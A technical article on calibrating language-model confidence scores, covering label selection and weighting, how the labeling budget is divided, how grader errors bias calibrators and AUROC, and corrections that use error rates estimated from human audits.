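### Selecting on correctness

Selection that favors wrong answers changes the odds of being right at every score:

odds in the sample = true odds × (chance of selecting a right answer ÷ chance of selecting a wrong one)

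Suppose the developer keeps all 95 wrong answers from the example and a random 95 of the 905 right ones. The ratio in the formula is then 0.105. Among the kept answers, accuracy falls from 95% to 67% in the high group and from 50% to 9.5% in the low group. A more flexible calibrator would not help, since it would fit the 67% more closely, and more labels of the same kind would not help either.

Giving each right answer a weight of 905/95, about 9.5, restores the true figures. Platt scaling can also use a shortcut from epidemiology, which *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) describes for logistic regression in general. The developer fits the curve without weights, then subtracts the logarithm of the selection ratio from the offset, which here means adding 2.25. The shortcut is reliable only if the curve is correctly specified. In an invented example, Fithian and Hastie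 fit a misspecified model of how eating oatmeal affects the risk of a rare disease. In the full population, oatmeal appears to multiply the odds of disease by about 4. In a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it appears to multiply them by 0.44, even after the correction. Temperature scaling has no offset to adjust, so it needs the weights.

Ma and colleagues suggest putting more wrong answers in the calibration set, but they did not test this. Taken literally, the suggestion requires the developer to know which answers are wrong before labeling them. Fithian and Hastie's method selects examples using known outcomes, but it is designed to save computation on huge labeled datasets, and fitting a temperature takes almost no computation.

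To use fewer labels, the developer needs a way to predict which answers are wrong before labeling them. Selecting answers with low confidence scores is safe, for the reason given above. Selecting by question difficulty or by disagreement among repeated samples may find more errors, but both can be related to correctness even among answers with the same score.

For example, suppose that repeated samples disagree on 100 of the 900 high-scoring answers. Of those 100, 25 are wrong, as are 20 of the other 800. The developer labels 25 answers from each subgroup. These 50 labels contain 6.9 errors on average, compared with 2.5 in a random sample of 50. Without weights, the accuracy of the high-scoring answers appears to be 86% instead of 95%, and a help desk with a cutoff of 0.9 would send all 900 to an employee. Weighting each label by 4 in the first subgroup and 32 in the second brings the estimate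 back to 95%.

Finding nearly three times as many errors reduces the standard error of that 95% only from 0.031 to 0.029, because most of the errors come from the small subgroup and carry small weights. The best division, 13 labels from the subgroup with disagreement and 37 from the other, reduces it to 0.026.

### What weights require and what they cost

Weighting works only if every answer had some chance of being selected. A developer who labels only the 100 lowest-scoring answers has no labels that could represent the rest. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) suggests picking a small fraction of the answers uniformly at random and the others by whatever rule the developer prefers.

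They also derive the correct weights for answers chosen one at a time. In that case the usual weight, one over the chance of selection, is slightly wrong because each pick removes an answer from the pool. If the pool has N answers, the developer labels M of them, and q is the chance with which the m-th pick fell on the answer it did, its weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1 )

Under uniform random selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight equals 1.

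Farquhar and colleagues found that these weights improved linear regression but could harm the training of neural networks, where the selection bias sometimes acted as a useful brake on overfitting. Temperature and Platt scaling resemble linear regression in the relevant way, since each label moves the whole curve. The result is therefore a reason to use weights with them, though Farquhar and colleagues did not test calibrators. (Similar weights can also help move a calibrator from one domain to another.)

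This also adds variance, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out, and with language models the added variance can cancel the benefit. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a surrogate model that needed less compute to decide which answers to label, and estimated a language model's performance with less data than standard practice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the method from classification to generated answers, with a separate weight for each answer. With 100 labels, the adapted method did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to questions that were easy for the surrogate but hard for the target model. These questions were unlikely to be selected, so the few that were selected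 had enormous weights.

Liu and colleagues got better results by sorting the questions into five groups according to how much the meaning of the surrogate's ten sampled answers varied. They drew at random within each group, so all answers in a group had the same weight. With 70 labels, the mean squared error of the estimated accuracy was up to 28% lower than under random sampling, and the method saved 22.9% of the labels on average. To keep labeling rates similar across groups, they added 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which cannot exceed 0.5. As a result, no group had more than about 1.7 times the labeling rate of another, apart from rounding. By comparison, the even split in the example of 1,000 answers labels low-scoring answers at nine times the rate of high-scoring ones.

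### Targeted and random selection compared

Those experiments estimated accuracy, which is simpler than fitting a calibrator. Ji and colleagues studied a task closer to fitting a calibrator, estimating ECE in ten bins. Their method repeatedly picks the score bin where another label should reduce uncertainty the most, then labels a random answer from it. They compared it with random sampling, and the table gives the average error of the estimate after 100 labels, as a percentage of the true ECE.

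| Dataset | Random | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (images) | 40.8% | 22.1% |
| SVHN (images of house numbers) | 80.6% | 36.6% |
| DBpedia (text) | 125.9% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 21.5% | 23.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 22.3% | 28.7% |

Targeted selection roughly halved the error on three datasets and increased it on two. Both columns use the model's average score in each bin as a starting guess, weighted as heavily as two labels. With only 20 labels, that guess made more difference than the choice of which answers to label. On ImageNet, the guess cut the error from 199% to 52%, and targeted selection then cut it to 36%.

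Few studies directly compare ways of choosing which answers to label when fitting a calibrator. The most relevant to language models is *Label with Confidence*, in which Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024) at Amazon calibrated a version of Llama2-7B fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions about products. They fitted a separate calibrator to each of twelve tasks, most with around 1,000 products, using 10, 20, 50 or 100 labels.

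Hovsepian and colleagues concentrate labels where the raw score is probably miscalibrated. They use the gap between the raw score and the score after temperature scaling fitted on similar tasks as a proxy for the unknown error. One version of their method stratifies by this gap, and the other selects answers with probability proportional to it. Both scores come from the same logits the new calibrator receives, so the selection uses no outside information about correctness. They describe no weights, but by the argument above they need weights only if the calibrator is misspecified.

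Before calibration, adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that sets its bins from the data, averaged 0.070 over the twelve tasks. Vector scaling, in the table below, extends temperature scaling with separate parameters for "yes" and "no".

| Labels per task | Calibrator | Random | Stratified by gap | Proportional to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Vector scaling | 0.123 | 0.098 | 0.110 |
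| 20 | Vector scaling | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.063 |
| 50 | Vector scaling | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.053 |
| 100 | Vector scaling | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| 100 | Temperature scaling | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.060 |

Hovsepian and colleagues report a 46% reduction in error from calibration and a 10% advantage over random selection, both based on the 0.038 in the fourth row. Random selection with the same 100 labels achieves a 40% reduction. The difference of 0.004 is small compared with the standard deviation across tasks, which is 0.015 to 0.019, and neither targeted version is consistently better than the other. With temperature scaling and 100 labels, random selection did slightly better. This is weak evidence for targeting, and it comes from one model on one kind of task.

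Most other work on choosing labels aims to train a better model, and the common rule of labeling whatever the model is least confident about is meant to raise accuracy. The method in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025) instead labels the images with the highest estimated calibration error, using low confidence to break ties, then retrains the classifier on all the labels so far. On CIFAR-10, the final ECE was 0.261, against 0.287 with random selection, and accuracy was 67.0% against 63.8%. An ECE of 0.261 is still very high, and the experiment doesn't show which labels would be best for fitting a calibrator afterward. Even for training, selection rules don't always beat random selection. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested several on models that predict which of two summaries people prefer, and none was significantly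 better.

### Dividing labels between improving, fitting and checking

The labeling budget has to cover the test set as well as the calibration set. The test set should be a random sample of answers, or a sample with known weights, because the test estimates an average over all answers. Labels can also be used to train a better confidence score.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compares these uses for a hospital that wants to accept some of a model's answers about medical images without review. The hospital needs a cutoff above which, with 95% confidence, at most 20% of the answers are wrong. The paper tests five general-purpose vision-language models and measures certified coverage, the share of answers above such a cutoff. Certified coverage is zero if there are too few labels to establish a cutoff.

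The models that answer the questions stay fixed, but the labels can be used to adapt a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal states whether its answer is correct. The hospital starts with a probe trained on 20,000 questions about ordinary photographs. It can keep this probe and use every label to set the cutoff, or train a new probe on half of the labels and set the cutoff with the other half. The table gives certified coverage for one type of probe on SLAKE, a set of questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, averaged over five draws of labels.

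| Model | 500 labels, all for the cutoff | 500 labels, half for a new probe | 1,000 labels, all for the cutoff | 1,000 labels, half for a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.7% | 5.1% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 5.7% | 43.0% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15.0% | 18.9% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| All five models, one cutoff | 0.0% | 9.8% | 6.8% | 37.6% |

With 1,000 labels, training a new probe was the better use of the labels for all three models. With 500, the original probe already worked well for Qwen3-VL-8B, and leaving only half the labels for the cutoff eliminated almost all of its coverage. For the five models together, using a quarter of the 500 labels for the probe instead of half raised coverage from 9.8% to 14.5%. With 1,000 labels, no uneven split beat the even one.

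Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried using the first half of the labels to Platt-scale the original probe. With 1,000 labels, this gave 15.0% for the five models together, because it put their scores on a common scale. It is unlikely to help with a single model, because Platt scaling leaves the same choice of cutoffs and uses up labels that could have helped certify a cutoff.

Skipping the check would be a mistake. When the researchers simply chose the most permissive cutoff with at most 20% errors among the labeled answers, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. With a certified cutoff, this happened in 1 of 210. Their correctness labels came from a language model judge, so these error rates are relative to its grading. (Auditing such a judge would take a further share of any human labels.)

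A label also helps less when the answer is closely related to others already labeled. SLAKE has 2,094 questions about only 180 images, and answers about the same image are likely to be right or wrong together. For a guarantee that covers new images, Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted each image as one observation. With 1,000 labels, this reduced coverage from 6.8% to zero for the original probe and from 37.6% to 30.6% for the new one. A hospital with a fixed budget would therefore do better to spread its labels across many images than to concentrate them on a few.

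## How grading errors distort a fitted calibrator

When the grader rejects a correct answer or accepts a wrong one, the answer enters the calibration set with the wrong label and nothing to distinguish it from correctly labelled answers. If the grader makes each kind of error at a constant rate, simple arithmetic gives the effect on the fit.

Let a be the false-positive rate, and let b be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, which is one minus the false-negative rate. (Neither has anything to do with the slope and offset of Platt scaling.) Take all the answers with the same score and call their true accuracy m. The grader accepts a share b of the correct ones and a share a of the wrong ones, so the observed accuracy is

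bm + a(1 − m) = a + (b − a)m

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this relation for a model's overall accuracy. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) derives it separately for each confidence bin, which is the form relevant to a calibrator. The table applies the relation to a strict grader (a = 0.05, b = 0.85) and a lenient one (a = 0.30, b = 0.90).

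| True accuracy | Observed, strict grader | Observed, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and gives equal numbers of answers scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. It looks overconfident under the strict grader, which marks only 77% of its 0.9 answers correct. Histogram binning would replace the three scores with 0.77, 0.45 and 0.13. Fitting a temperature to these grades would give 1.45 instead of the correct value of 1, changing the scores to 0.82, 0.50 and 0.18.

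The top row matters to anyone who uses a confidence cutoff. If a grader rejects 15% of correct answers, observed accuracy can't exceed 0.85, so apart from sampling noise, histogram binning and isotonic regression will never return a confidence above 0.85. A help desk that sends only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would send none, however good its model was.

A lenient grader does more harm when true accuracy is low. Observed and true accuracy are equal at m = a / (a + 1 − b), which is 0.25 for the strict grader and 0.75 for the lenient one. Below that point, observed accuracy is higher than true accuracy. If a model gives a score of 0.6 to answers that are right half the time, the lenient grader's labels will make that score look perfectly calibrated.

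More labels do not remove the bias from grading errors. They only make the estimate of the wrong accuracy more precise. At a true accuracy of 0.9, the strict grader's errors shift the observed accuracy by 0.13. The standard error is already smaller than this shift with only 11 labels in the bin, and it is 0.013 with 1,000 labels.

### Wrong labels added on purpose

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* tested this on medical image classifiers by replacing 20% of the calibration labels with a random other class and keeping the test labels clean. With k classes, this gives b = 0.8 and a = 0.2/(k − 1). The table shows the adaptive calibration error for one network, ResNet-50. The last column is the drop in observed accuracy that the formula predicts from the model's overall accuracy.

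| Images | Accuracy | No calibrator | Temperature scaling, clean labels | Temperature scaling, 20% wrong labels | Predicted drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 65.8% | 0.046 | 0.016 | 0.118 | 0.127 |
| Skin lesions | 91.1% | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.188 | 0.179 |
| Colon tissue | 86.0% | 0.115 | 0.022 | 0.130 | 0.168 |

The errors are close to the predicted drop for two datasets and somewhat smaller for the third. In eight of the nine dataset-network combinations, fitting a temperature to the noisy labels left the scores worse calibrated than leaving them unscaled. The fitted temperature rose linearly with the noise level because each additional wrong label made the model look slightly more overconfident.

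Such noise harms calibration much more than it harms training. In another experiment, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* put the same share of wrong labels in both the training set and the calibration set, and used a training method designed for noisy labels. On skin lesions, 20% noise lowered accuracy only from 90.9% to 89.8%, but temperature scaling on the noisy labels then raised the calibration error from 0.048 to 0.191. At 5% noise, temperature scaling raised the error only slightly, from 0.035 to 0.043.

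The same reversal occurs in a model that reads text as in these image classifiers. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, retrained Laya, the option-picking model from their calibration study, after replacing some of its training labels with wrong options. The training program fits its temperatures on part of the same corrupted data. They did not change the test labels.

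| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | 0.070 |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.1% | 0.064 |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 71.2% | 0.131 |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 53.8% | 0.244 |
| 20%, the most confusable option | 79.4% | 72.2% | 0.089 |

At 10% noise the ECE is slightly better than with clean labels, although the model has gone from overconfident to underconfident. ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its sign, so it may not show this change. In the last row, confidence fell about as far as with 20% random errors, and the gap is smaller only because accuracy fell further. Khan and Misri point out that their experiment mixes two causes, since wrong labels lower a model's confidence during training and also distort the temperatures. They made only one run at each noise level.

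### When the same grader marks the test set

The damage was visible in both experiments because the test labels were clean. A developer with only one grader has to use it to label the test set too, and the worse-calibrated scores then appear better calibrated. In the example with three scores, the raw scores are perfectly calibrated, and the fitted values of 0.77, 0.45 and 0.13 are off by 0.07 on average. Measured against the strict grader's labels, however, the raw scores have an ECE of 0.07 and the fitted values have an ECE of zero.

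Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found this reversal in real answers. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B 300 questions from three question-answering datasets and asked each model for the probability that its answer was correct. They graded the answers by exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is the same as a reference answer, and fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to the resulting labels. For each model and dataset, they then chose the option with the lowest Brier score from the two fitted curves, the raw confidence and a constant. Under these labels, a fitted curve had the lowest score in four of the six cases and a constant in the other two.

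They froze these choices before having people mark the held-out answers. Of the 141 answers that the annotators could call right or wrong, 115 were correct. Exact match had rejected 48 of those 115 and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. In the formula, a is 0 and b is 0.58, so exact match gave an accuracy of 47.5% instead of 81.6%.

The chosen rules had a Brier score 0.239 lower than the raw confidence when scored against the exact-match labels, but 0.103 higher (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) when scored against human labels on the same answers. With a cutoff of 0.8, for every 100 answers, the chosen rules accepted 57.4 fewer correct ones than the raw confidence did, or about seven in ten of all the correct answers, and rejected only 7.8 more wrong ones.

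An exact identity explains how each grading error contributes. If two rules give an answer confidences p and p′, the grader's label is s and the true label is y, then grading with s instead of y changes the difference between their squared errors by

−2(p − p′)(s − y)

In an example from Feng and colleagues, exact match rejected a correct answer. Isotonic regression lowered that answer's confidence from 1.00 to 0.72, so the identity gives a shift of −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.56 in favor of isotonic regression. An error has no effect if both rules give the answer the same confidence. Exact match made errors in one direction only, so none canceled out, and every error that had an effect favored the less confident rule.

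A repeat on 255 new questions gave a much smaller loss. Raw confidence still scored better against the human labels, but by 0.017, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.060. The algebra determines the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the questions and on how much the competing rules disagree.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found a milder case. They graded DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA by matching their answers against the dataset's lists of accepted answers, then inspected every answer marked wrong. The matching had rejected "Hazell" where the list had "James Hazell", and one reference answer was wrong about how many Grand Slam titles the tennis player Jimmy Connors had won. Correcting the labels raised measured accuracy by four points for DeepSeek and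 three for Sonnet, and made both models look considerably better calibrated.

Even three or four points can matter when a model is rarely wrong. DeepSeek's false-negative rate was only about 4%, but the model was right about 91% of the time, so wrongly rejected answers made up a large share of its apparent errors. Of the 14 answers first marked wrong, four were correct and a fifth was disputed. A wrongly rejected answer with a high confidence score looks like overconfidence, which is usually what is being studied. The audit may also have overcorrected slightly, because Meyer and colleagues did not inspect the answers that the matching had accepted.

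### Errors that follow the score

The formula with fixed a and b assumes that the grader is equally reliable on confident and doubtful answers. If its reliability varies, each score has its own a and b, and the observed accuracy at any score can be above or below the true accuracy. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves error rates that vary with example difficulty to future work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a judge's error rates may also differ between two models, which makes comparing the models riskier than measuring either one.

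Answer length is the best-documented cause. ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure, combines the share of the reference that appears in the answer with the share of the answer that appears in the reference. Suppose again that the reference is "Mary Shelley". The correct answer "The novel Frankenstein was written by Mary Shelley" contains the whole reference, but only two of its eight words match, so it scores 0.4, below the common cutoff of 0.5. The wrong answer "Percy Shelley" scores 0.5.

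Many confidence scores, such as the product of token probabilities rather than their geometric mean, also depend on length. If the grader is length-biased, such a score will seem to predict correctness even if it doesn't.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are short, with a score of 0.9, and half are long, with a score of 0.6, and that 75% of each are right. The score does not separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. A grader accepts 95% of the correct short answers, 60% of the correct long ones and no wrong ones. The measured AUROC is then 0.63. Histogram binning would return 0.71 for the short answers and 0.45 for the long ones, a difference caused by the grader rejecting more of the correct long answers.

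Santilli and colleagues prove the general result by picking an accepted answer and a rejected answer at random. If the grader is right about both, the accepted one has the higher confidence with a probability equal to the true AUROC. If it is wrong about both, the probability is one minus the true AUROC. If it is wrong about just one, the two answers are either both correct or both wrong, so the order is a coin flip. Write u for the share of accepted answers that are correct and v for the share of rejected answers that are wrong. Provided that the grader's errors are unrelated to the score once the true label is fixed, adding up the cases gives

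measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (u + v − 1)

The last factor does not depend on the confidence score, so every method's AUROC moves toward 0.5 by the same proportion and the ranking of methods does not change. With the strict grader, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74 if the model is right half the time and to 0.62 if it is right 90% of the time. The second drop is larger because more than half of the answers the grader rejects are correct. A calibrator is more vulnerable to grading errors than a ranking is, because it has to get the level of accuracy right as well as the order.

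If the grader tends to accept confident answers whether or not they are right, accepted answers are more likely to have higher confidence than rejected ones, and the measured AUROC is too high. If it tends to reject confident answers, the measured AUROC is too low. The size of the error depends on the confidence method, so grading errors can change how the methods rank by AUROC.

Santilli and colleagues tested this with seven correctness functions, eight confidence methods, four models of about 7 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. Changing only the grader changed how the methods ranked. Counting the words or characters in an answer did about as well as more sophisticated methods when the grader measured word overlap or compared embeddings, but it came last when a language model judged the answers. To decide which graders to trust, they collected four human judgments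 on each of 450 answers. The language model judges agreed with people best, and ROUGE-L with the usual cutoffs agreed poorly.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports the same pattern for methods that detect hallucinations, or made-up facts. Their performance dropped steeply when a language model judge validated against people replaced word overlap as the grader. Researchers could also abuse this sensitivity by choosing a grader that favors a particular method. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) deliberately picked correctness functions to favor particular methods and counted how often each then reached the top three. A biased grader affects the ranking more when it mislabels a larger share of answers.

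Language model judges are less sensitive to length, but probably still affected by it. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), an outside judge's errors correlated with text length at 0.17, which is weak but larger than any comparable correlation for the paper's proposed detector.

### How good a grader has to be

Replacing exact match with a language model judge removes much of the bias, and how much remains depends largely on the reference answers. Feng and colleagues had people look up the facts behind 384 answers from EVOUNA, a collection of answers by five question-answering systems. They measured the errors of eight common graders and of their own, FactForm, which accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise checks it against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The last two columns below show what the formula gives for those error rates.

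| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | True accuracy of 0.9 appears as | True accuracy of 0.5 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Answer contains a reference | 5.8% | 28.4% | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| BEM, a model trained to compare answers | 39.5% | 15.3% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Language model judge, right or wrong | 2.7% | 19.8% | 0.72 | 0.41 |
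| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% | 0.83 | 0.50 |

(For graders that give partial credit, the percentages are average scores.)

The language model judge still rejects a fifth of the correct answers, mainly because it is given only the references, which have gaps. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers that EVOUNA marks as incorrect are factually correct. While developing FactForm, they had found 26 such answers. These averaged about 0.3 out of 1 from judges given only the references, and between 0.65 and 0.78 from judges also given retrieved facts. The advantage of retrieved facts disappears where the references are complete and current. On answers that EVOUNA marks as correct, the plain judge was more accurate than FactForm.

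Other evidence suggests that judge errors can be rare enough to ignore. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to put either a short final answer or a statement of uncertainty in a box. A program read the statements of uncertainty, and a language model judged, yes or no, whether each answer matched the reference. Ren and colleagues checked 100 random outputs by hand and found one judge error, on a long paraphrase. They concluded that judge noise did not materially affect their results. Even if the judge had graded all 100 outputs, one error would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 5%. Their setup also made grading about as easy as it can be for free text.

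Grading was less reliable on longer text. Meyer and colleagues had Sonnet 5 check 100 claims from short biographies against Wikipedia articles. It marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts after reading the claims themselves.

The formula also shows when an error rate is small enough. The shift in observed accuracy is

a(1 − m) − (1 − b)m

If the grader accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 1% of correct ones, then at a true accuracy of 0.9 the shift is −0.008. That is less than the standard error from 1,000 labels in the bin, so almost any developer can ignore it. At a true accuracy of 0.99, the same grader gives an observed accuracy of 0.98, which roughly doubles the apparent error rate. A developer with a cutoff of 0.99 therefore needs a far better grader than one with a cutoff of 0.8. The grader's errors also have to be unrelated to the score,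 since a low average error rate can hide a high one in some group, such as long answers.

Choosing between calibrators requires less accurate grading than fitting one. In another test, Feng and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rate the EVOUNA answers, then used each grader's labels to choose a rule for adjusting the ratings. Platt scaling was narrowly the best rule under human labels. Under the labels from most graders, including all three language model judges, the best was isotonic regression, whose Brier score was only 0.002 worse. Under exact match and a word-overlap measure, it was a constant, whose score was 0.042 worse. But the rules had been fitted to EVOUNA's own labels, so the test does not show how well a calibrator fitted to each grader's labels would have done.

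### Different judges for fitting and testing

Some researchers use different judges for the training and test labels. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, trained a model to recognize when two answers state the same fact. Qwen2.5-32B graded the training answers, and Llama-3.1-70B graded the test answers. The researchers had no specific reason to expect the two sets of labels to depend on each other, but using separate judges ruled this out "by construction".

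This is a sensible precaution for a model that reads the text of an answer. If a judge wrongly accepts answers in a certain style, such a model can learn the style and then score well in a test graded by the same judge. A calibrator that receives only a score has no access to the style, and a second judge helps much less there. The table uses the earlier examples of the perfectly calibrated model and the calibrator fitted to the strict grader's labels.

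| Who marks the test set | ECE of the raw scores | ECE of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect grader | 0 | 0.07 |
| The same strict grader | 0.07 | 0 |
| A different grader with the same error rates | 0.07 | 0 |
| The lenient grader | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The result in the third row would be the same even if the two graders made their errors on completely different answers, because ECE compares averages. Measured with the lenient grader's labels, the fit does look miscalibrated, but the perfect raw scores look nearly as bad. Two judges that use the same incomplete references will probably produce a result like the one in the third row, since both will reject the correct answers that the references omit.

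Santilli and colleagues warn against a closer kind of dependence, in which the same language model grades the answers and supplies the confidence scores. The same mistake may lead the model to give a false claim a high P(True) and then to grade it as correct. They expect the effect to be limited as long as judges given a reference answer make few errors. Choosing a judge from another model family is still an easy way to avoid it.

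Human labels on part of the test set are the more reliable check, and a few are enough to detect a large bias. Among answers with a true accuracy of 0.9, a hundred human labels give a standard error of 0.03, less than a quarter of the gap between 0.9 and the fitted 0.77. One can also use the same labels to estimate the grader's error rates and correct the fit.

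## Correcting for an imperfect grader

A developer who knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can remove the bias from a fit by changing the labels. As before, a is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and b is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Let A be 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, replace A with a corrected label:

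U = (A − a) / (b − a)

Among answers with the same score and a true accuracy of m, the average of A is a + (b − a)m. The average of U is therefore

(a + (b − a)m − a) / (b − a) = m

which is the true accuracy, whatever the score.

For the strict grader (a = 0.05, b = 0.85), an accepted answer counts as 1.1875 and a rejected one as −0.0625. Neither number is a valid probability, but on average they give the true accuracy. If the true accuracy is 0.9, the grader accepts 77% of the answers, and the corrected average is 0.77 × 1.1875 − 0.23 × 0.0625 = 0.90. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the same correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

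### Fitting with corrected labels

Histogram binning needs only the average of U in each bin. If the strict grader accepts 77 of the 100 answers in a bin, the bin's value is 0.90. If it happens to accept 90, the average is 1.0625, which Hanada and Futami reduce to 1.

For temperature scaling and Platt scaling, U takes the place of y in the log loss:

Corrected log loss = −(1/n) Σ [U ln q + (1 − U) ln(1 − q)]

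For a fixed q, log loss is linear in the label, so any substitute label with the right average gives the right expected loss. In the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated model, fitting to the strict grader's raw verdicts gave a temperature of 1.45. With corrected labels, the expected loss is lowest at the correct temperature of 1.

The corrected loss for an accepted answer falls without limit as q approaches 1, because 1 − U is −0.1875. Many standard loss functions also require labels between 0 and 1. Hanada and Futami compute the same loss as ln(1 + e^z) − Uz, where z is the calibrated log-odds. This is still a convex function of the slope and offset, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one, but they restrict both parameters to a fixed range to keep them from growing without limit.

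Noisy temperature scaling, an earlier method for medical image classifiers, applies the correction to the observed accuracy in each bin and chooses the temperature that best matches the corrected accuracies. When each wrong label is picked at random from the other classes, as in the earlier experiment on medical images, the share of wrong labels determines both a and b, so the developer needs to know only that share.

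### What the correction costs

Dividing by b − a also magnifies the noise. The standard error of a corrected bin average is the standard error of the observed accuracy divided by b − a. The table shows the effect in a bin with a true accuracy of 0.9. Its last two rows use the error rates that Feng and colleagues measured.

| Grader | b − a | Accepted counts as | Rejected counts as | Standard error, 100 answers | Answers needed to match 100 perfect labels |
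|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.030 | 100 |
| Strict | 0.80 | 1.19 | −0.06 | 0.053 | 307 |
| Lenient | 0.60 | 1.17 | −0.50 | 0.061 | 415 |
| Language model judge | 0.78 | 1.26 | −0.03 | 0.058 | 369 |
| Exact match | 0.17 | 5.86 | −0.06 | 0.218 | 5,284 |

Tripling or quadrupling the number of answers is usually affordable when a program does the grading. Errors in a and b are more troublesome, because grading more answers does not reduce them. If the developer uses estimates â and b̂, the estimated accuracy is off by

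[ (1 − m)(a − â) + m(b − b̂) ] / (b̂ − â)

With the strict grader and m = 0.9, estimating b as 0.80 instead of 0.85 gives an accuracy of 0.96.

### Learning the error rates from a human audit

The most direct way to estimate a and b is to have people mark some of the same answers as the grader. The estimate of b is the share of human-approved answers that the grader accepted, and the estimate of a is the share of human-rejected answers that it accepted. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tests this in simulations with the lenient grader's error rates, 200 human labels and 1,000 graded answers. The 95% intervals, which allow for noise in both samples, contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the grader's errors happened to cancel.

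If people are going to mark answers anyway, the developer could use their labels alone, which is often better for estimating overall accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares using a grader with using only human labels, given the same number of human labels and an unlimited supply of graded answers. A grader that is equally reliable on right and wrong answers has to be correct at least 85% of the time to be worth using. At 90%, it helps only if the evaluated model's accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven language model judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

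This comparison changes for a calibrator, which needs the accuracy at each score, because the same two error rates apply at every score. Suppose people mark 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. If the developer uses these labels to correct the strict grader and has unlimited graded answers, the corrected accuracy of a bin at 0.9 has a standard error of 0.045. If the developer instead spreads the 100 human labels evenly over ten bins, the standard error is 0.095. The grader is therefore more useful for histogram binning than for Platt scaling, which can fit one curve to all 100 labels.

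The best mix of answers in the audit depends on the grader. To estimate overall accuracy, the ratio of wrong to right answers should be about

(1/p − 1) × √( a / (1 − b) )

where p is the share of all answers that the grader accepts. For the strict grader with p = 0.77, that means about 15 wrong answers and 85 right ones in an audit of 100. At low scores the estimate depends mostly on a, so a developer who cares about those scores should include more wrong answers.

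The audit relies on the assumption that the grader's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right, and are the same in the audit as in the calibration set. The proportion of right answers can differ between the two sets, because the developer computes a from the wrong answers and b from the right ones.

### Learning the error rates without human labels

Two graders can be enough if the confidence score carries some information about correctness. The method goes back to a 1980 paper by Siu Hui and Stephen Walter on diagnostic tests. The developer splits the answers into a low-score group and a high-score group, and records how often each grader accepts an answer in each group and how often both do. Suppose the strict and lenient graders both mark every answer, and the true accuracies, unknown to the developer, are 0.5 in the low-score group and 0.9 in the high-score group.

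| Group | Strict accepts | Lenient accepts | Both accept | Both, if verdicts were unrelated | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
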